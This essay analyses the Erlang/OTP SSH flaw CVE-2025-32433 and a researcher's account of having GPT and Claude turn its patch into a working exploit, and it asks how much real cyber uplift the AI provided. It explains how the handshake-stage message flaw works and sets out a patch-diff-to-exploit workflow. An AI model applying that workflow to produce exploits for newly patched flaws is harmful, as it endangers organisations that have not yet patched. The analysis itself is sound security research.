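# The AI-assisted exploit for the Erlang/OTP SSH flaw CVE-2025-32433 and what it shows about cyber uplift

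## The flaw, its fix and the meaning of uplift

CVE-2025-32433 is a security flaw in Erlang/OTP, a programming language and set of software libraries that the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson developed. Its name is its entry number in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The flaw was in the SSH component, which lets administrators log in to a machine remotely, and it allowed anyone who could reach that component over a network to run commands on the machine without logging in. The maintainers released a fix on 16 April 2025. The next day the security researcher Matt Keeley, writing for Platform Security, described how GPT-4 and other AI tools had helped him turn the fix into a working exploit, a program that an attacker can use to take advantage of a flaw.

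The exploit worked, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed. Cyber uplift here means the difference the AI made to whether Keeley, or someone less skilled, could write the exploit, and how soon. Judging it requires some knowledge of the flaw and of how much a published fix reveals to a reader without AI.

### Erlang/OTP and where it runs

Ericsson created Erlang in the 1980s for systems that handle many connections at once and must not go down. OTP, originally short for Open Telecom Platform, is the collection of libraries and tools that comes with the language. Despite the name, neither is specific to telecoms. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, finds Erlang/OTP in telecoms and 5G networks, financial systems and operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. Administrators often manage such systems remotely through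 Erlang's own SSH server.

Much of this software is built into other companies' products. *Cyber Security Alert* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns of a supply-chain risk because networking equipment often contains Erlang. Cisco had to check its own product lines to find out which ones included it. TZ-CERT's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Cisco Products (CVE-2025-32433)* (2025), a Tanzanian government notice based on Cisco's findings, lists network-management software, mobile-network equipment and small-business routers among the affected products.

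Few of these servers are exposed to the open internet. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, counted 169 in April 2025 using the search engine Shodan, and Unit 42's scans between 16 April and 9 May found 275 hosts. Many Erlang programs don't expose their SSH server to outsiders. The security researcher Solar Designer (2025), in *Re*, a mailing-list reply, relayed that Phoenix, a web framework that runs on Erlang, does not do so by default. The counts probably understate the problem, because an attacker already inside a private network can reach machines that internet scans can't find.

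### Three layers and a missing check

SSH, or Secure Shell, is the standard way to control a distant computer through a text prompt. Fabian Bäumer of Ruhr University Bochum, one of the people who found the flaw, explained it two days after the fix came out. In *Re*, Bäumer (2025) describes SSH as three protocols that normally run in order. In the first, the transport layer, the two machines agree on encryption methods, exchange keys and set up a secure link, and the server proves its identity. In the authentication layer, the client proves its identity, for instance with a password. The connection layer starts only after that. It handles the tasks people use SSH for, such as opening a remote shell or running a command, and divides the secure link into logical channels to keep these tasks separate.

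Erlang's SSH server did not properly check which stage a connection had reached. A client still in the opening handshake could therefore send connection-layer messages that made the server open a channel and run a command, without giving a username or password. The command ran with the server's own privileges, so if the server ran as the administrator account, an attacker could take full control of the machine.

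Many well-known exploits depend on memory corruption. The attacker sends input that overwrites part of a program's memory and uses this to control the program. This is difficult because the layout of memory can change each time the program starts. The Erlang flaw is a logic error, so exploiting it doesn't require corrupting memory. The server runs the attacker's command through its normal function for running commands, but does so before the attacker has logged in. Bäumer and colleagues call the flaw a "straightforward layer violation".

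The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. According to MITRE's *Erlang/OTP SSH Vulnerable to Pre-Authentication RCE* (2025), the official CVE record, the attacker can work over a network, needs no account and no action by a user, and can expect the attack to succeed every time. A successful attack can cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the damage can spread past the SSH server to other parts of the system, which CVSS calls a changed scope. Under NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the score for a flaw with a changed scope is 1.08 times the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, capped at 10. For this flaw, that is 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89), or about 10.7, so the cap applies. With an unchanged scope, it would have scored 9.8.

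The 10.0 score does not measure how easy it is to write an exploit. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, tells scorers to assume that the attacker has already located and identified the flaw. "Low" attack complexity means that the attack works repeatedly, whatever the attacker knows. A flaw could take a month of expert work to exploit for the first time and still score 10.0.

The fix adds a small check to the server, which now disconnects any client that sends a connection-layer message before logging in. Erlang/OTP's maintainers shipped it in versions 27.3.3, 26.2.5.11 and 25.3.2.20, with a regression test to check that the fault does not return. Erlang/OTP's *Patch Package OTP 25.3.2.20 Released* (2025) describes the change in a single line, which explains that the server disconnects when it receives a connection-protocol message from an unauthenticated user. That note went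 out at 17:08 Central European Summer Time on 16 April, more than two hours before Bäumer (2025), in *CVE-2025-32433*, announced the flaw to the main open-source security mailing list. A reader who knew SSH well could have guessed from that line what the old version did wrong.

### How the Bochum team found it

The team came across the flaw while testing whether SSH servers followed a rule called strict key exchange, which requires a server to disconnect if it receives any message that the handshake does not need. Makers of SSH software had introduced the rule in response to Terrapin, an attack that Bäumer and two colleagues published in 2024. In that attack, someone sitting between client and server slips extra messages into the handshake.

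They used state machine learning, which needs no access to source code. A state machine is a map of the conditions a program can be in and the messages that move it from one condition to another. A learning program sends sequences of messages to the server, records the replies and builds a provisional map. A second component then searches for sequences where the server's replies differ from what the map predicts, and the learning program uses each difference to correct the map. The map is final when the search finds no more differences.

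The learner's alphabet had 94 message symbols, where earlier studies of SSH had used at most 21. It included messages that don't belong in a handshake, such as those of the connection layer. To test each guess, the team's program took the normal handshake, usually four messages long, and inserted up to two extra messages in every possible position. One extra message can go in five positions, and two can be arranged in 15 ways, which gives 1 + 94 × 5 + 94² × 15 = 133,011 sequences. The program also tried thousands of random sequences. The team tested ten SSH servers, once for each type of key exchange that a server supported, and learned 33 state machines. Seven of the ten servers broke the strict rule. Two, including Erlang's, had serious security holes.

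The clue in Erlang's map was that a request to open a channel during the handshake moved the server into a new state, and a request to close the channel moved it back. A server that ignored the early message would have stayed in the same state. The researchers then tested the server with their own SSH software and found that it held its answers until the handshake was over, then sent them, including command output, still before any login. Bäumer thinks SSHamble, an existing tool for testing SSH servers, had missed the flaw because the server was silent during the handshake.

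The method the team describes uses no language model. The learner is a published algorithm from a standard software library. People chose the alphabet, a step the team says "requires expert knowledge of the protocol", and noticed that the odd state was worth a closer look. The AI tools in Keeley's story came in only after this. By then the flaw was an N-day, meaning it was public and patched, unlike a zero-day, which the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed.

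### What a patch gives away

A patch diff, a line-by-line comparison of software before and after a fix, helps researchers locate an N-day flaw because the programmers' changes are usually close to the mistake. Security researchers were working from diffs long before language models. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) recalls the flaw behind Blaster, a computer worm that spread through Windows machines in 2003. The flaw's discoverers refused to publish any details. The post's author, who was then writing detection rules for a security product, worked with colleagues to compare the patched and unpatched software using a tool called bindiff. From the differences they built a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows a flaw can be used. By 2008 Errata Security was doing this a couple of times a month. For a major flaw, the firm thought there was a pretty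 good chance that somebody had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch. Dale Peterson's *automatic patch based exploit generation* (2008) describes the same routine among researchers, busiest around the second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft releases its patches.

Both posts were reactions to *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a paper in which Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tried to automate the routine. Their approach was based on how programmers fix bugs. Many flaws arise because a program accepts input it should refuse, and the usual fix adds a check that refuses it. The new check therefore shows where the flaw is and what condition triggers it. An input that fails the check in the new version is probably an exploit for the old one.

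In their toy example, a program adds 2 or 3 to a number from the user and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so near the top of the range the sum wraps round to almost zero, and the program reserves far too little. The patched version checks that the sum is larger than the original number, which tells an attacker to look for a number whose sum comes out smaller. For real programs, their system compared the two versions, picked out the new checks, and wrote a logical formula describing inputs that would reach a check and fail it. A solver then found an input that fitted the formula, and the researchers tried it on the old version. This worked for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. For three of the five, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

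Errata Security thought the paper oversold this. Brumley and colleagues counted as an exploit any input that broke a stated safety rule, and some of theirs at first did no more than crash the program. To take control, they had to repeat the attack until the memory layout happened to suit it. A full exploit, in Errata Security's experience, takes five steps:

1. Find what the patch changed.
2. Work out which inputs trigger the changed code.
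3. Build a network packet or file that actually gets there.
4. Turn the bug into control of the machine.
5. Adapt the result to different versions of the target.

The 2008 system automated the second step, which the firm considered the quickest.

That objection seems fair, and the five steps also show how unusual the Erlang flaw is. Erlang/OTP is open source, so the diff is readable text. The fix is an added check of the kind Brumley and colleagues looked for, and it covers connection-layer messages in general, so finding what triggers the flaw takes little searching. Taking control of the machine then requires no extra work, because running commands is a normal function of the connection layer. Differences between targets should also matter less than usual, since the exploit doesn't depend on memory layout. Most of the remaining work is in the third step, writing a program that implements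 enough of SSH to send the right messages in the right form. Errata Security describes that step as the hardest in general, though SSH is at least publicly documented.

Speed matters because patches spread slowly. Brumley and colleagues cite a measurement in which it took about 24 hours for 80 per cent of machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch, so an attacker who had an exploit within minutes would have it before most of those machines had checked. Erlang patches take even longer to arrive where the software is built into a router, because the router's maker has to issue an update first. Attackers later targeted the flaw in real systems.

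### Uplift as a difference

Cyber uplift is how much more someone can do in a cyberattack, or how much faster they can do it, with AI than with the other means available to them. An account like Keeley's shows only what someone achieved with AI, not the counterfactual, which is what the same person would have achieved in the same time without it. That person would still have had the diff, search engines, the SSH documentation and any code that other people had published. Someone who finishes an exploit in an afternoon with a chatbot might have needed several more days without it, or might have finished just as quickly.

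Suppose an expert needs ten hours to turn a patch into a working exploit by hand, and four hours with an AI model. The uplift is the six hours saved. The expert could have written the exploit without the model, but six hours can matter a lot while most machines are still unpatched.

A novice given the same patch might give up after forty hours without AI but succeed in twenty-five with it. The novice can then do something they couldn't do before, and if there are many such novices, the number of possible attackers goes up. We can infer very little about this effect from an expert's time savings, because the expert may be supplying the judgement that the novice lacks, such as noticing when the model's code is wrong.

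The model also increases volume, since in a forty-hour week the expert from the example could get through four patches by hand and ten with the model. The extra six might well be for minor flaws that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and a defender who had relied on that neglect would have to patch them too.

All of these figures depend on the counterfactual, which can change within hours. Suppose that on the same day a stranger posts a working exploit for the same flaw, and the expert can download and test it in one hour. The AI model hasn't changed, so producing an exploit with it still takes four hours. For anyone willing to use the stranger's exploit, the model's uplift on this flaw has fallen from six hours to less than zero.

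## How Keeley and the AI tools made the exploit

Keeley knew before he started that someone could exploit the flaw, because another team had just done it. On 17 April 2025, the attack team at Horizon3, a company that tests its customers' security by attacking their networks, wrote on X that it had reproduced the flaw and built a quick proof of concept. The team called this "surprisingly easy" and expected public exploits soon. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32433* (2025) reproduces the full message. Horizon3 attached an animation of its exploit running but did not publish the code.

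Keeley describes how he made the exploit in *How I Used AI to Create a Working Exploit*, his Platform Security post dated 17 April 2025. He saw Horizon3's message on X and wondered whether an AI could write the exploit for him if the job was that easy.

### From the message to a working exploit

Keeley began by copying text from the animation, which showed the lines that Horizon3's program printed as it ran, and giving it to GPT as a hint. He thought the text wasn't much, but that it might push the model in the right direction. Programs like this often print a line at each stage, so GPT may have been able to work out the rough order of the attack. It's hard to know how much that helped, because Keeley did not publish the full conversation.

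Next he looked up one affected version and one fixed version in the official Erlang/OTP advisory, already intending to compare them. He gave GPT what he calls a basic prompt, and it wrote instructions for copying the SSH component's source code from Erlang/OTP's public repository as it was before and after the fix.

GPT then wrote a short script that listed the lines that differed between the two copies. This was convenient, but the task didn't need a language model. Programmers routinely compare folders of text files, and Git, the version-control system that holds Erlang's code, has a command for it.

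The resulting patch diff was unusually informative because the maintainers had written a comment in plain English beside the new check. The comment cites the SSH standard and explains that messages of this type belong after authentication, so the server must disconnect a client that sends one early. Konstantin Lazarev, who later wrote an exploit by hand, reprints the main changes in *State Machine Err-ly RCE in Erlang/OTP SSH Server* (2025). GPT's script compared all the Erlang source files in the component, so its output should have included both the comment and the regression test.

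GPT picked out the new check from the diff and explained the flaw correctly. But this is weak evidence that the model could find a flaw by reasoning about code, because the comment beside the check contains nearly the same explanation.

GPT then wrote an exploit, but it failed. Keeley took the code to Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed it. He ran the new version against a vulnerable server on his own machine. The exploit worked, making the server write a test file to disk without anyone logging in.

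Repairing the first exploit may have been the hardest part. By then Keeley had the location of the flaw and an explanation of it. The remaining work was mostly building network messages that reach the vulnerable code, which Errata Security considered the hardest step. If the first exploit failed at that step, Claude rather than GPT got past the main obstacle.

### Who supplied each step

| Step | Supplied by | Details |
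|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Keeley | He picked the flaw after reading Horizon3's message |
| First hint | Public source | Horizon3's animation, from which Keeley copied the text |
| Affected and fixed versions | Public source | The Erlang/OTP advisory, which Keeley looked up |
| Decision to compare the versions | Keeley | He had this in mind before asking GPT for help with it |
| Instructions for copying the two versions | Model | GPT |
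| Comparison script | Model | GPT |
| The fix, with its comment and test | Public source | Erlang/OTP's code repository |
| Explanation of the flaw | Model | GPT, working from the diff |
| First exploit | Model | GPT; it did not work |
| Move to a different tool | Keeley | He took the failed code to Cursor |
| Repair | Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7, in Cursor |
| Test on a vulnerable server | Keeley | He ran it on his own machine |

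The models did nearly all of the writing, while Keeley decided what to do next and checked whether each step had worked. Some of his decisions, such as to compare the two versions, may have taken seconds, but a person without his background might not have made them.

Keeley also had experience in security. Help Net Security's *PoC exploit for critical Erlang/OTP SSH bug is public (CVE-2025-32433)* (2025) describes him as a security researcher with two organisations, Platform Security and ProDefense. He released the exploit through ProDefense's account on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The same account hosts Avocado, a framework for controlling machines after a break-in, and Eshu, a common language for several such frameworks. Because the account belongs to an organisation, it isn't clear which of these tools Keeley worked on, but the people around him had experience building attack tools.

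The summary near the top of the post gives GPT-4 a larger role than the steps below it support. According to the summary, GPT-4 "figured out what commit introduced the fix". A commit is a single recorded change to a code repository, identified by a long number. GPT-4's instructions include one of these numbers and a note that the commit introduces version 5.2.10 of the SSH component. But OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists three commits that fix the flaw, and GPT-4's is not one of them. It may be the commit that assembled the new release, which already included the fix. That commit would work just as well for a comparison, but it would mean that GPT-4 identified the fixed version, which Keeley had already found in the advisory, and not the specific change.

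Keeley doesn't explain where the commit number came from either. A model can't recall the number of a commit made after its training ended, so either GPT looked it up on the web, which would be a bit of independent research, or Keeley supplied it, which would make the work in this row of the table partly his.

### The timeline

Bäumer announced the flaw on the open-source security mailing list at 17:28 UTC on 16 April. Horizon3 posted its message on X at 19:05:41 UTC on 17 April. That time comes from the message's ID number, 1912945580902334793, which X generated from the time of posting. Dividing the ID by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives 456,081,767,297, the number of milliseconds from a fixed moment on 4 November 2010 to the time of posting.

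The best evidence of when Keeley published the exploit is a message Solar Designer sent to the same mailing list at 02:30 UTC on 18 April, which said Keeley had "just published" it. The message included copies of the three files then in Keeley's repository: the exploit, a small Erlang SSH server and instructions for setting up a test machine. Solar Designer had not run the exploit but saw nothing obviously wrong with it.

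| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April, 17:28 | Bäumer announces the flaw | – |
| 17 April, 19:05 | Horizon3 reports a private exploit | 25 h 37 min |
| 18 April, 02:30 | Solar Designer announces Keeley's code | 33 h 1 min |
| 18 April, 17:19 | A Telegram channel links to Keeley's post | 47 h 50 min |

Defenders therefore had about 33 hours between disclosure and a public exploit. But by Keeley's account, he started only after seeing Horizon3's message, so the work took at most 7 hours 25 minutes, including any time he spent on other things or on preparing the files for release. That is consistent with his statement that it took "an afternoon".

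Horizon3 had a working exploit less than 26 hours after disclosure, before Keeley had begun. The team didn't say in its message whether it had used AI.

The date on Keeley's post doesn't quite fit the other records. The first outside trace of the post is the Telegram link, which GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, recorded on the afternoon of 18 April. Solar Designer's first message linked only to the code. Late that evening, Solar Designer wrote that there was "now" a blog post as well, and described the exploit as made "mostly by AI". Keeley may have released the code on 17 April by local time and the post some hours later, since 02:30 UTC on 18 April was still the evening of 17 April in the United States. Tenable also dates the exploit to 17 April.

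### Was it the first public exploit?

In the title of his post, Keeley claims that he made the exploit "Before Public PoCs Existed". The word "public" matters because at least two private exploits already existed or appeared at about the same time. Horizon3 had one, and so did Peter Girnus of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys information about flaws from researchers and passes it to the software's makers.

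The news site BleepingComputer reported that ProDefense published its exploit on GitHub soon after the private ones, and that someone else put one on Pastebin, where people can post text anonymously. Girnus confirmed that the ProDefense exploit, which is Keeley's, was valid, but he could not get the Pastebin one to work. Vumetric's *Critical Erlang/OTP SSH RCE bug now has public exploits, patch now* (2025), an entry in a news index, dates the BleepingComputer report to 19 April, and Digitpatrox reposted the report's text.

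The Pastebin exploit may have come first. When Solar Designer announced Keeley's code, Solar Designer also mentioned a "fake exploit" for the flaw that was on a pastebin and did not look malicious. If this was the file that Girnus tried, it was public before the announcement but didn't work, so it was not really a proof of concept. But neither account identifies the file, and there could have been more than one.

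Two other GCVE entries are harder to dismiss. The first links the flaw to a gist, a short piece of text or code that a user posts on GitHub. The entry has the label "exploited" and a timestamp of 19:14 UTC on 17 April, nine minutes after Horizon3's message and more than seven hours before the announcement of Keeley's code. The second, from 22:35 UTC the same evening, links to a gist by a user called darses and has the weaker label "seen".

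Neither entry records what the gist contained. CIRCL's *GistSight* (2025), which gathers information for databases of this kind, looks for gists that mention a CVE number and sends the database a link and the gist's creation time. A copy of the advisory or a script that only checks a server's version would be enough to produce an entry. Users can also edit a gist after creating it, so an exploit added on 19 April could have a timestamp from two days earlier. The label "exploited" is a reason to take the first entry more seriously, but it doesn't establish that the gist contained working code at 19:14.

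Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* adds some doubt by stating that several exploits were public "as of April 17", without giving their order. These could include the Pastebin file and, depending on the time zone, Keeley's own exploit.

Keeley's exploit was probably the first working one made public, but this is unproven. If another working exploit was already online at 19:14, the models provided less uplift. Even then, Keeley and the models may not have copied it, and the steps he describes don't depend on it.

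### Gaps in Keeley's account

There is good evidence that the exploit works. Girnus and the user darses both tested it. In the notes to *CVE-2025-32433 PoC*, a collection of research on the flaw, darses lists two successful attacks with Keeley's code among the test runs that network-monitoring tools recorded. But Keeley's post is the only evidence of how he and the models produced the exploit.

Keeley's post contradicts itself about which tool fixed the exploit. In the summary, Keeley writes of GPT-4's exploit, "When it didn't work? It debugged it and fixed it too." In the body, the repair happens in Cursor with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The body is more likely to be right, because it is specific and someone trying to promote GPT-4 would have no reason to invent a role for another company's model. But the summary is easier to quote, and Help Net Security printed it on 22 April. Its readers would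 have concluded that one model did everything from reading the CVE entry to fixing the code. Tenable credited both ChatGPT and Cursor.

Keeley also doesn't specify which model he meant by "GPT-4", so other researchers can't repeat his work with the same model, and the case is hard to use as a measure of what any particular model could do at the time. By April 2025, OpenAI had released several models whose names began that way, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and they differed in ability. The original GPT-4 was two years old.

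The most serious gap in Keeley's account is probably the lack of a full transcript or log of attempts. He shows some of what GPT produced, but a reader can't tell how many prompts he used, how often he corrected the model, or how many versions failed before one worked. It's also unclear whether Claude found the fault by itself or Keeley told it where to look. He writes that the job took an afternoon "with the right prompts", but an expert's prompts can contain much of the solution. A prompt that names the faulty line, for example, leaves the model less to work out than one that asks "Why doesn't this work?"

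According to Keeley's post, ChatGPT wrote it. That makes the wording less reliable as evidence, though it doesn't make the experiment false, and Keeley is responsible for what he published under his own name. The summary's claim that GPT-4 "not only understood the CVE description" but also found and fixed everything else may be Keeley's considered judgement or ChatGPT's overstated version of his notes. ChatGPT could also have introduced the confusion over who made the repair, although Keeley could equally have made that mistake himself.

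## The case for and against calling it uplift

Keeley writes, in a passage that Help Net Security reprinted, that a few years earlier the job would have required "specialized Erlang knowledge and hours of manual debugging". He is claiming both that a model can make up for not knowing an unusual programming language and that it saves time, since the job now took him an afternoon.

The claim about time is weaker than it sounds, because the work took an afternoon even with the models, and Keeley doesn't say how many hours it would have taken by hand. The models may have saved him almost no time if he meant four hours, or most of two working days if he meant twenty.

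### The argument for uplift

The fullest argument that draws on the case is in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), by Benjamin Murphy of Harvard Law School and the independent researcher Twm Stone. It focuses on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone think most of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. They expect AI to change this by making attacks cheaper and giving attackers working exploits sooner.

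The Erlang case is part of the argument about speed. When a software maker discloses a flaw, the CVE entry usually lists the affected versions and briefly describes the problem, which helps customers decide whether they need the patch. Murphy and Stone argue that these entries historically gave attackers too little to work with, so many attacks began only after a researcher published a proof of concept. They think this may no longer be true, and Keeley's exploit is their first example.

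Their second example is Stone's own work on CVE-Bench, a set of tests that measure whether AI agents can exploit real flaws in web software. Stone exploited several flaws rated high or critical within hours, using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the CVE descriptions and each program's change history. Keeley's result looks less like a fluke because Stone succeeded on several flaws with an older model than the one that repaired Keeley's exploit. But Murphy and Stone don't report how many flaws Stone tried, how many attempts failed or how long he would have needed by hand.

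In both examples, the researcher also had access to the fix, so the examples support the claim that a description and a public fix are enough. That claim mostly concerns open-source software. Models do much worse with a description alone. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, under that condition, they produced valid proofs of concept for 8 per cent of the web flaws tested.

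For the Erlang case, Murphy and Stone cite a press report by Thomas Claburn and the 2008 paper by Brumley and colleagues, not Keeley's post. They say a researcher asked GPT-4 to analyse the patches and create a proof of concept. They don't mention that he used text from Horizon3's animation, that GPT's exploit failed, or that Claude fixed it. Leaving out Claude's fix doesn't weaken their argument much, because an attacker can switch models too. The missing Horizon3 text matters more, since an attacker may not always have another team's output to copy.

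Murphy and Stone also cite a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, who found that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average, compared with an afternoon here. But Ablon and Bogart studied zero-days, and their average is a poor guide to a flaw as easy as this one. Horizon3 had a private exploit about a day after disclosure. If it worked without AI, a model could have saved a similar team at most about a day.

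A comparison with 2023 seems to favour the uplift reading. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test whether it could help find and exploit flaws. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough to process at once, but it "performed poorly at building exploits" and was no improvement on existing tools for that task. Two years later, Keeley had a working exploit within hours of starting.

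In Keeley's account, though, GPT explained the flaw but its exploit didn't work, which fits the 2023 findings fairly well. The working exploit came from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much newer model than the original GPT-4. So the case is some evidence that models improved between 2023 and 2025, but weak evidence that GPT-4 could write a working exploit. Models have improved much further since then. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos produced its first exploit from a Windows kernel patch within 31 minutes.

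Another argument for uplift doesn't depend on how long the work took. Keeley started because he wondered whether an AI could do it, so without the models he might not have written an exploit at all. Tools that make an attempt easier can increase the number of people who try, even if each of them could have succeeded without the tools.

### What the regression test contained

Solar Designer (Alexander Peslyak) raised the main objection on the security mailing list late on 18 April. He called the result "very impressive" but suggested that the fix's regression test might have helped, because it was "almost a public PoC".

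A regression test for a security fix often has to do much of what an attacker would do, because checking that a server now refuses a forbidden message means sending one. Erlang/OTP's test acts as a client that begins a normal handshake and then, without logging in, asks the server to open a channel and run a harmless calculation. The test passes if the server disconnects. An unpatched server would accept the request, which is the flaw. The test's name includes the abbreviation for remote code execution, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine.

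Anyone reading the test could therefore learn which messages trigger the flaw, and when and in what order to send them during the connection. That completes the second of Errata Security's five steps, working out which inputs reach the changed code, and much of the third, building the network messages.

The test still wasn't a ready-made exploit. It is written in Erlang and relies on the project's own testing library to build the messages and manage the connection. Keeley's exploit is in Python, so he and the models had to reproduce what the library did. The exploit file that Solar Designer archived is small, at just under 4,000 bytes, or about a page or two of text.

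If the models worked from the test, much of their work was translating code between programming languages, which is easier than working out an attack from a description. But Solar Designer wrote only that the test might have helped, and without a transcript we can't tell how much GPT relied on it. GPT's first exploit also failed, so the test didn't make the rest of the job trivial for GPT.

### An exploit written without AI

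On 22 April Konstantin Lazarev of GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, published an exploit he labelled "AI-free". He started from the same fix and wrote that he was not familiar with Erlang. He could still follow the new check because of the plain-English comment beside it.

The comment refers to SSH messages by number. Lazarev looked up their meanings in the source code of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. He sometimes finds this quicker than reading the standard. He then turned to the regression test, which he thought contained "obvious hints" about which messages to send. Two numerical settings in his exploit match those in the test, so he may have copied them. An existing Python library performed the handshake and encryption, and he got the message format from the SSH standard. He ran the finished program against a vulnerable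 server on his own machine, where it created a harmless file.

Lazarev didn't need specialised Erlang knowledge, with or without a model, which is good evidence against Keeley's claim about skill. The third of the five steps also looks easier than usual, because someone else had already written most of the SSH code he needed.

Lazarev did need a different kind of experience. He knew that Wireshark's source would contain a list of message types, and that he could make the Python library send messages out of their normal order. A beginner might not have known that either tool existed. His exploit shows that a security professional could write one without AI, but a beginner might still have needed it.

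Lazarev's post isn't evidence for or against the claim about time, because he doesn't say how long the work took. Keeley's code had also been public for about four days by then. Lazarev mentions that the flaw had become known for the AI-assisted work, so even if he never looked at another exploit, he knew that one was possible and that someone had written it quickly.

Nobody ran the same task with and without AI under comparable conditions. A proper comparison would have needed people of similar skill, some using AI and some not, to start from the same patch before any exploit was public. That became very difficult within days, once participants could find finished exploits online. Later models may also have seen those exploits in training.

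### How each side can answer the other

Supporters of the uplift reading can reply that hints like these are normal. Open-source projects often publish a test and an explanation with a fix, and attackers can read both, so a model that needs such help will often get it. Willison (2026) relays an example from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Developers shared a fix publicly for discussion, and within about ten minutes a website was receiving probes for the flaw.

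This is a good answer if the concern is what attackers can do in practice. But the comment and the test, however common they are elsewhere, seriously weaken the Erlang case as evidence of how well a model reasons about unfamiliar code.

Sceptics can also point out that the hints help people without AI. Suppose a regression test cuts a professional's work from ten hours to three without a model, and from eight hours to one with a model. The model saves two hours either way, so the test hasn't changed the uplift, even though an exploit in one hour sounds much more impressive than an exploit in eight.

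For a novice, though, the hints might increase the uplift, because only a novice with a model could use them. Someone who can't read code gets little from a regression test, but a model can read it for them and turn it into a program. Neither Keeley nor Lazarev was a novice.

A similar disagreement arises because the flaw was easy to exploit. That limits how many hours a model could have saved, but it doesn't mean the model saved none. Flaws that are easy to exploit can also be very dangerous, as this one's maximum severity score shows, and attackers have little reason to prefer harder ones.

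How much a few hours matter depends on when defenders install the patch. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A firm that patches on day 14 is exposed for 12 days if an exploit appears on day 2, and for 10 days if it appears on day 4. The earlier exploit adds two days of exposure, but most of the danger comes from the slow patching.

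Speed mattered even less in Murphy and Stone's historical examples. The WannaCry worm spread in 2017, about two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The attackers who stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax that year also got in about two months after the flaw became public. Saving an afternoon, or even a week, would have made little difference to either attack.

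For slow-patching organisations, then, the more important part of Murphy and Stone's argument is that AI could increase the number of people able to attack. The Erlang case provides little support for this, because Keeley, a security professional, decided what to do at each stage. It's plausible that none of his decisions required rare knowledge and that a beginner could now copy them from his post, but his experiment didn't test this.

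### How others described the case

Later coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Help Net Security reported that Keeley had used text from Horizon3's message. It didn't mention the regression test, which Solar Designer had pointed out about three days earlier. Tenable repeated the view that making the exploit with ChatGPT and Cursor had been "fairly simple". That could suggest that the tools were capable or that the flaw was easy to exploit, and Tenable didn't try to distinguish between the two.

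The security company Rescana went further in an undated alert whose title refers to an AI-assisted zero-day targeting the Erlang SSH library. "Zero-day" is wrong, because the flaw was already an N-day when Keeley began. The error matters because a model helping someone find or exploit a zero-day would be much stronger evidence of uplift than anything Keeley reported.

The case seems to have had less influence on academic and policy writing. Murphy and Stone are an exception, and they use it more carefully than Rescana does, writing only that the old assumption about disclosure "may no longer be true". However, they do not mention that the fix came with a test that performed most of the attack.

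### The four disputed points

Both readings accept that the exploit worked and that the models wrote most of it. They disagree about four things:

1. Dependence on hints: whether the models could have produced the exploit without the comment, the regression test and the text from Horizon3's animation. Testing this would mean giving models the same flaw with different amounts of information.
2. The user's skill: whether someone without Keeley's experience could have got the same result, and whether that person would have failed without AI. This requires trials with beginners, because an expert's success can't settle it.
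3. Generality: whether the result applies to other flaws. Flaws that involve memory corruption, or software whose source code is secret, can leave much more work than this one did after the patch has revealed the mistake.
4. Effect on attacks: whether faster exploit writing leads to earlier or more frequent attacks. A published exploit can help attackers who never use AI, but it may also replace one that somebody else would have published a day later. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found no noticeable change so far in the time between disclosure and attack.

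## What later evidence says about the disputed points

### Dependence on hints

A year before Keeley's experiment, there was some evidence that GPT-4 needed a description of a flaw to exploit it. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten models on 15 known flaws, mostly in open-source software. Each model ran as an agent that could use tools such as a terminal and a web browser and act on the results. With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five tries, and succeeded in 40 per cent of all tries. Without the description, it exploited only one, although it identified the right flaw in five cases. The other nine models exploited none of the flaws.

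These results may overstate GPT-4's ability. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf, a critic, argued that it might have been applying exploits that others had already published. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports this objection and notes that Fang and colleagues released neither their prompts nor their test set, so outsiders couldn't easily check his claim.

A CVE description is also a different kind of hint from a patch. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, giving them the fix, the developer's note on it and the rest of the package, but no report describing the flaw. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded on 19.5 per cent when prompted directly and 58.4 per cent inside a larger system that ran each exploit, analysed the failures and rewrote the prompt. Qwen3.7-Plus, a much newer model,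 succeeded on 77.9 per cent with direct prompting and 85.3 per cent with rewritten prompts. The average cost ranged from 3 to 25 US cents per flaw.

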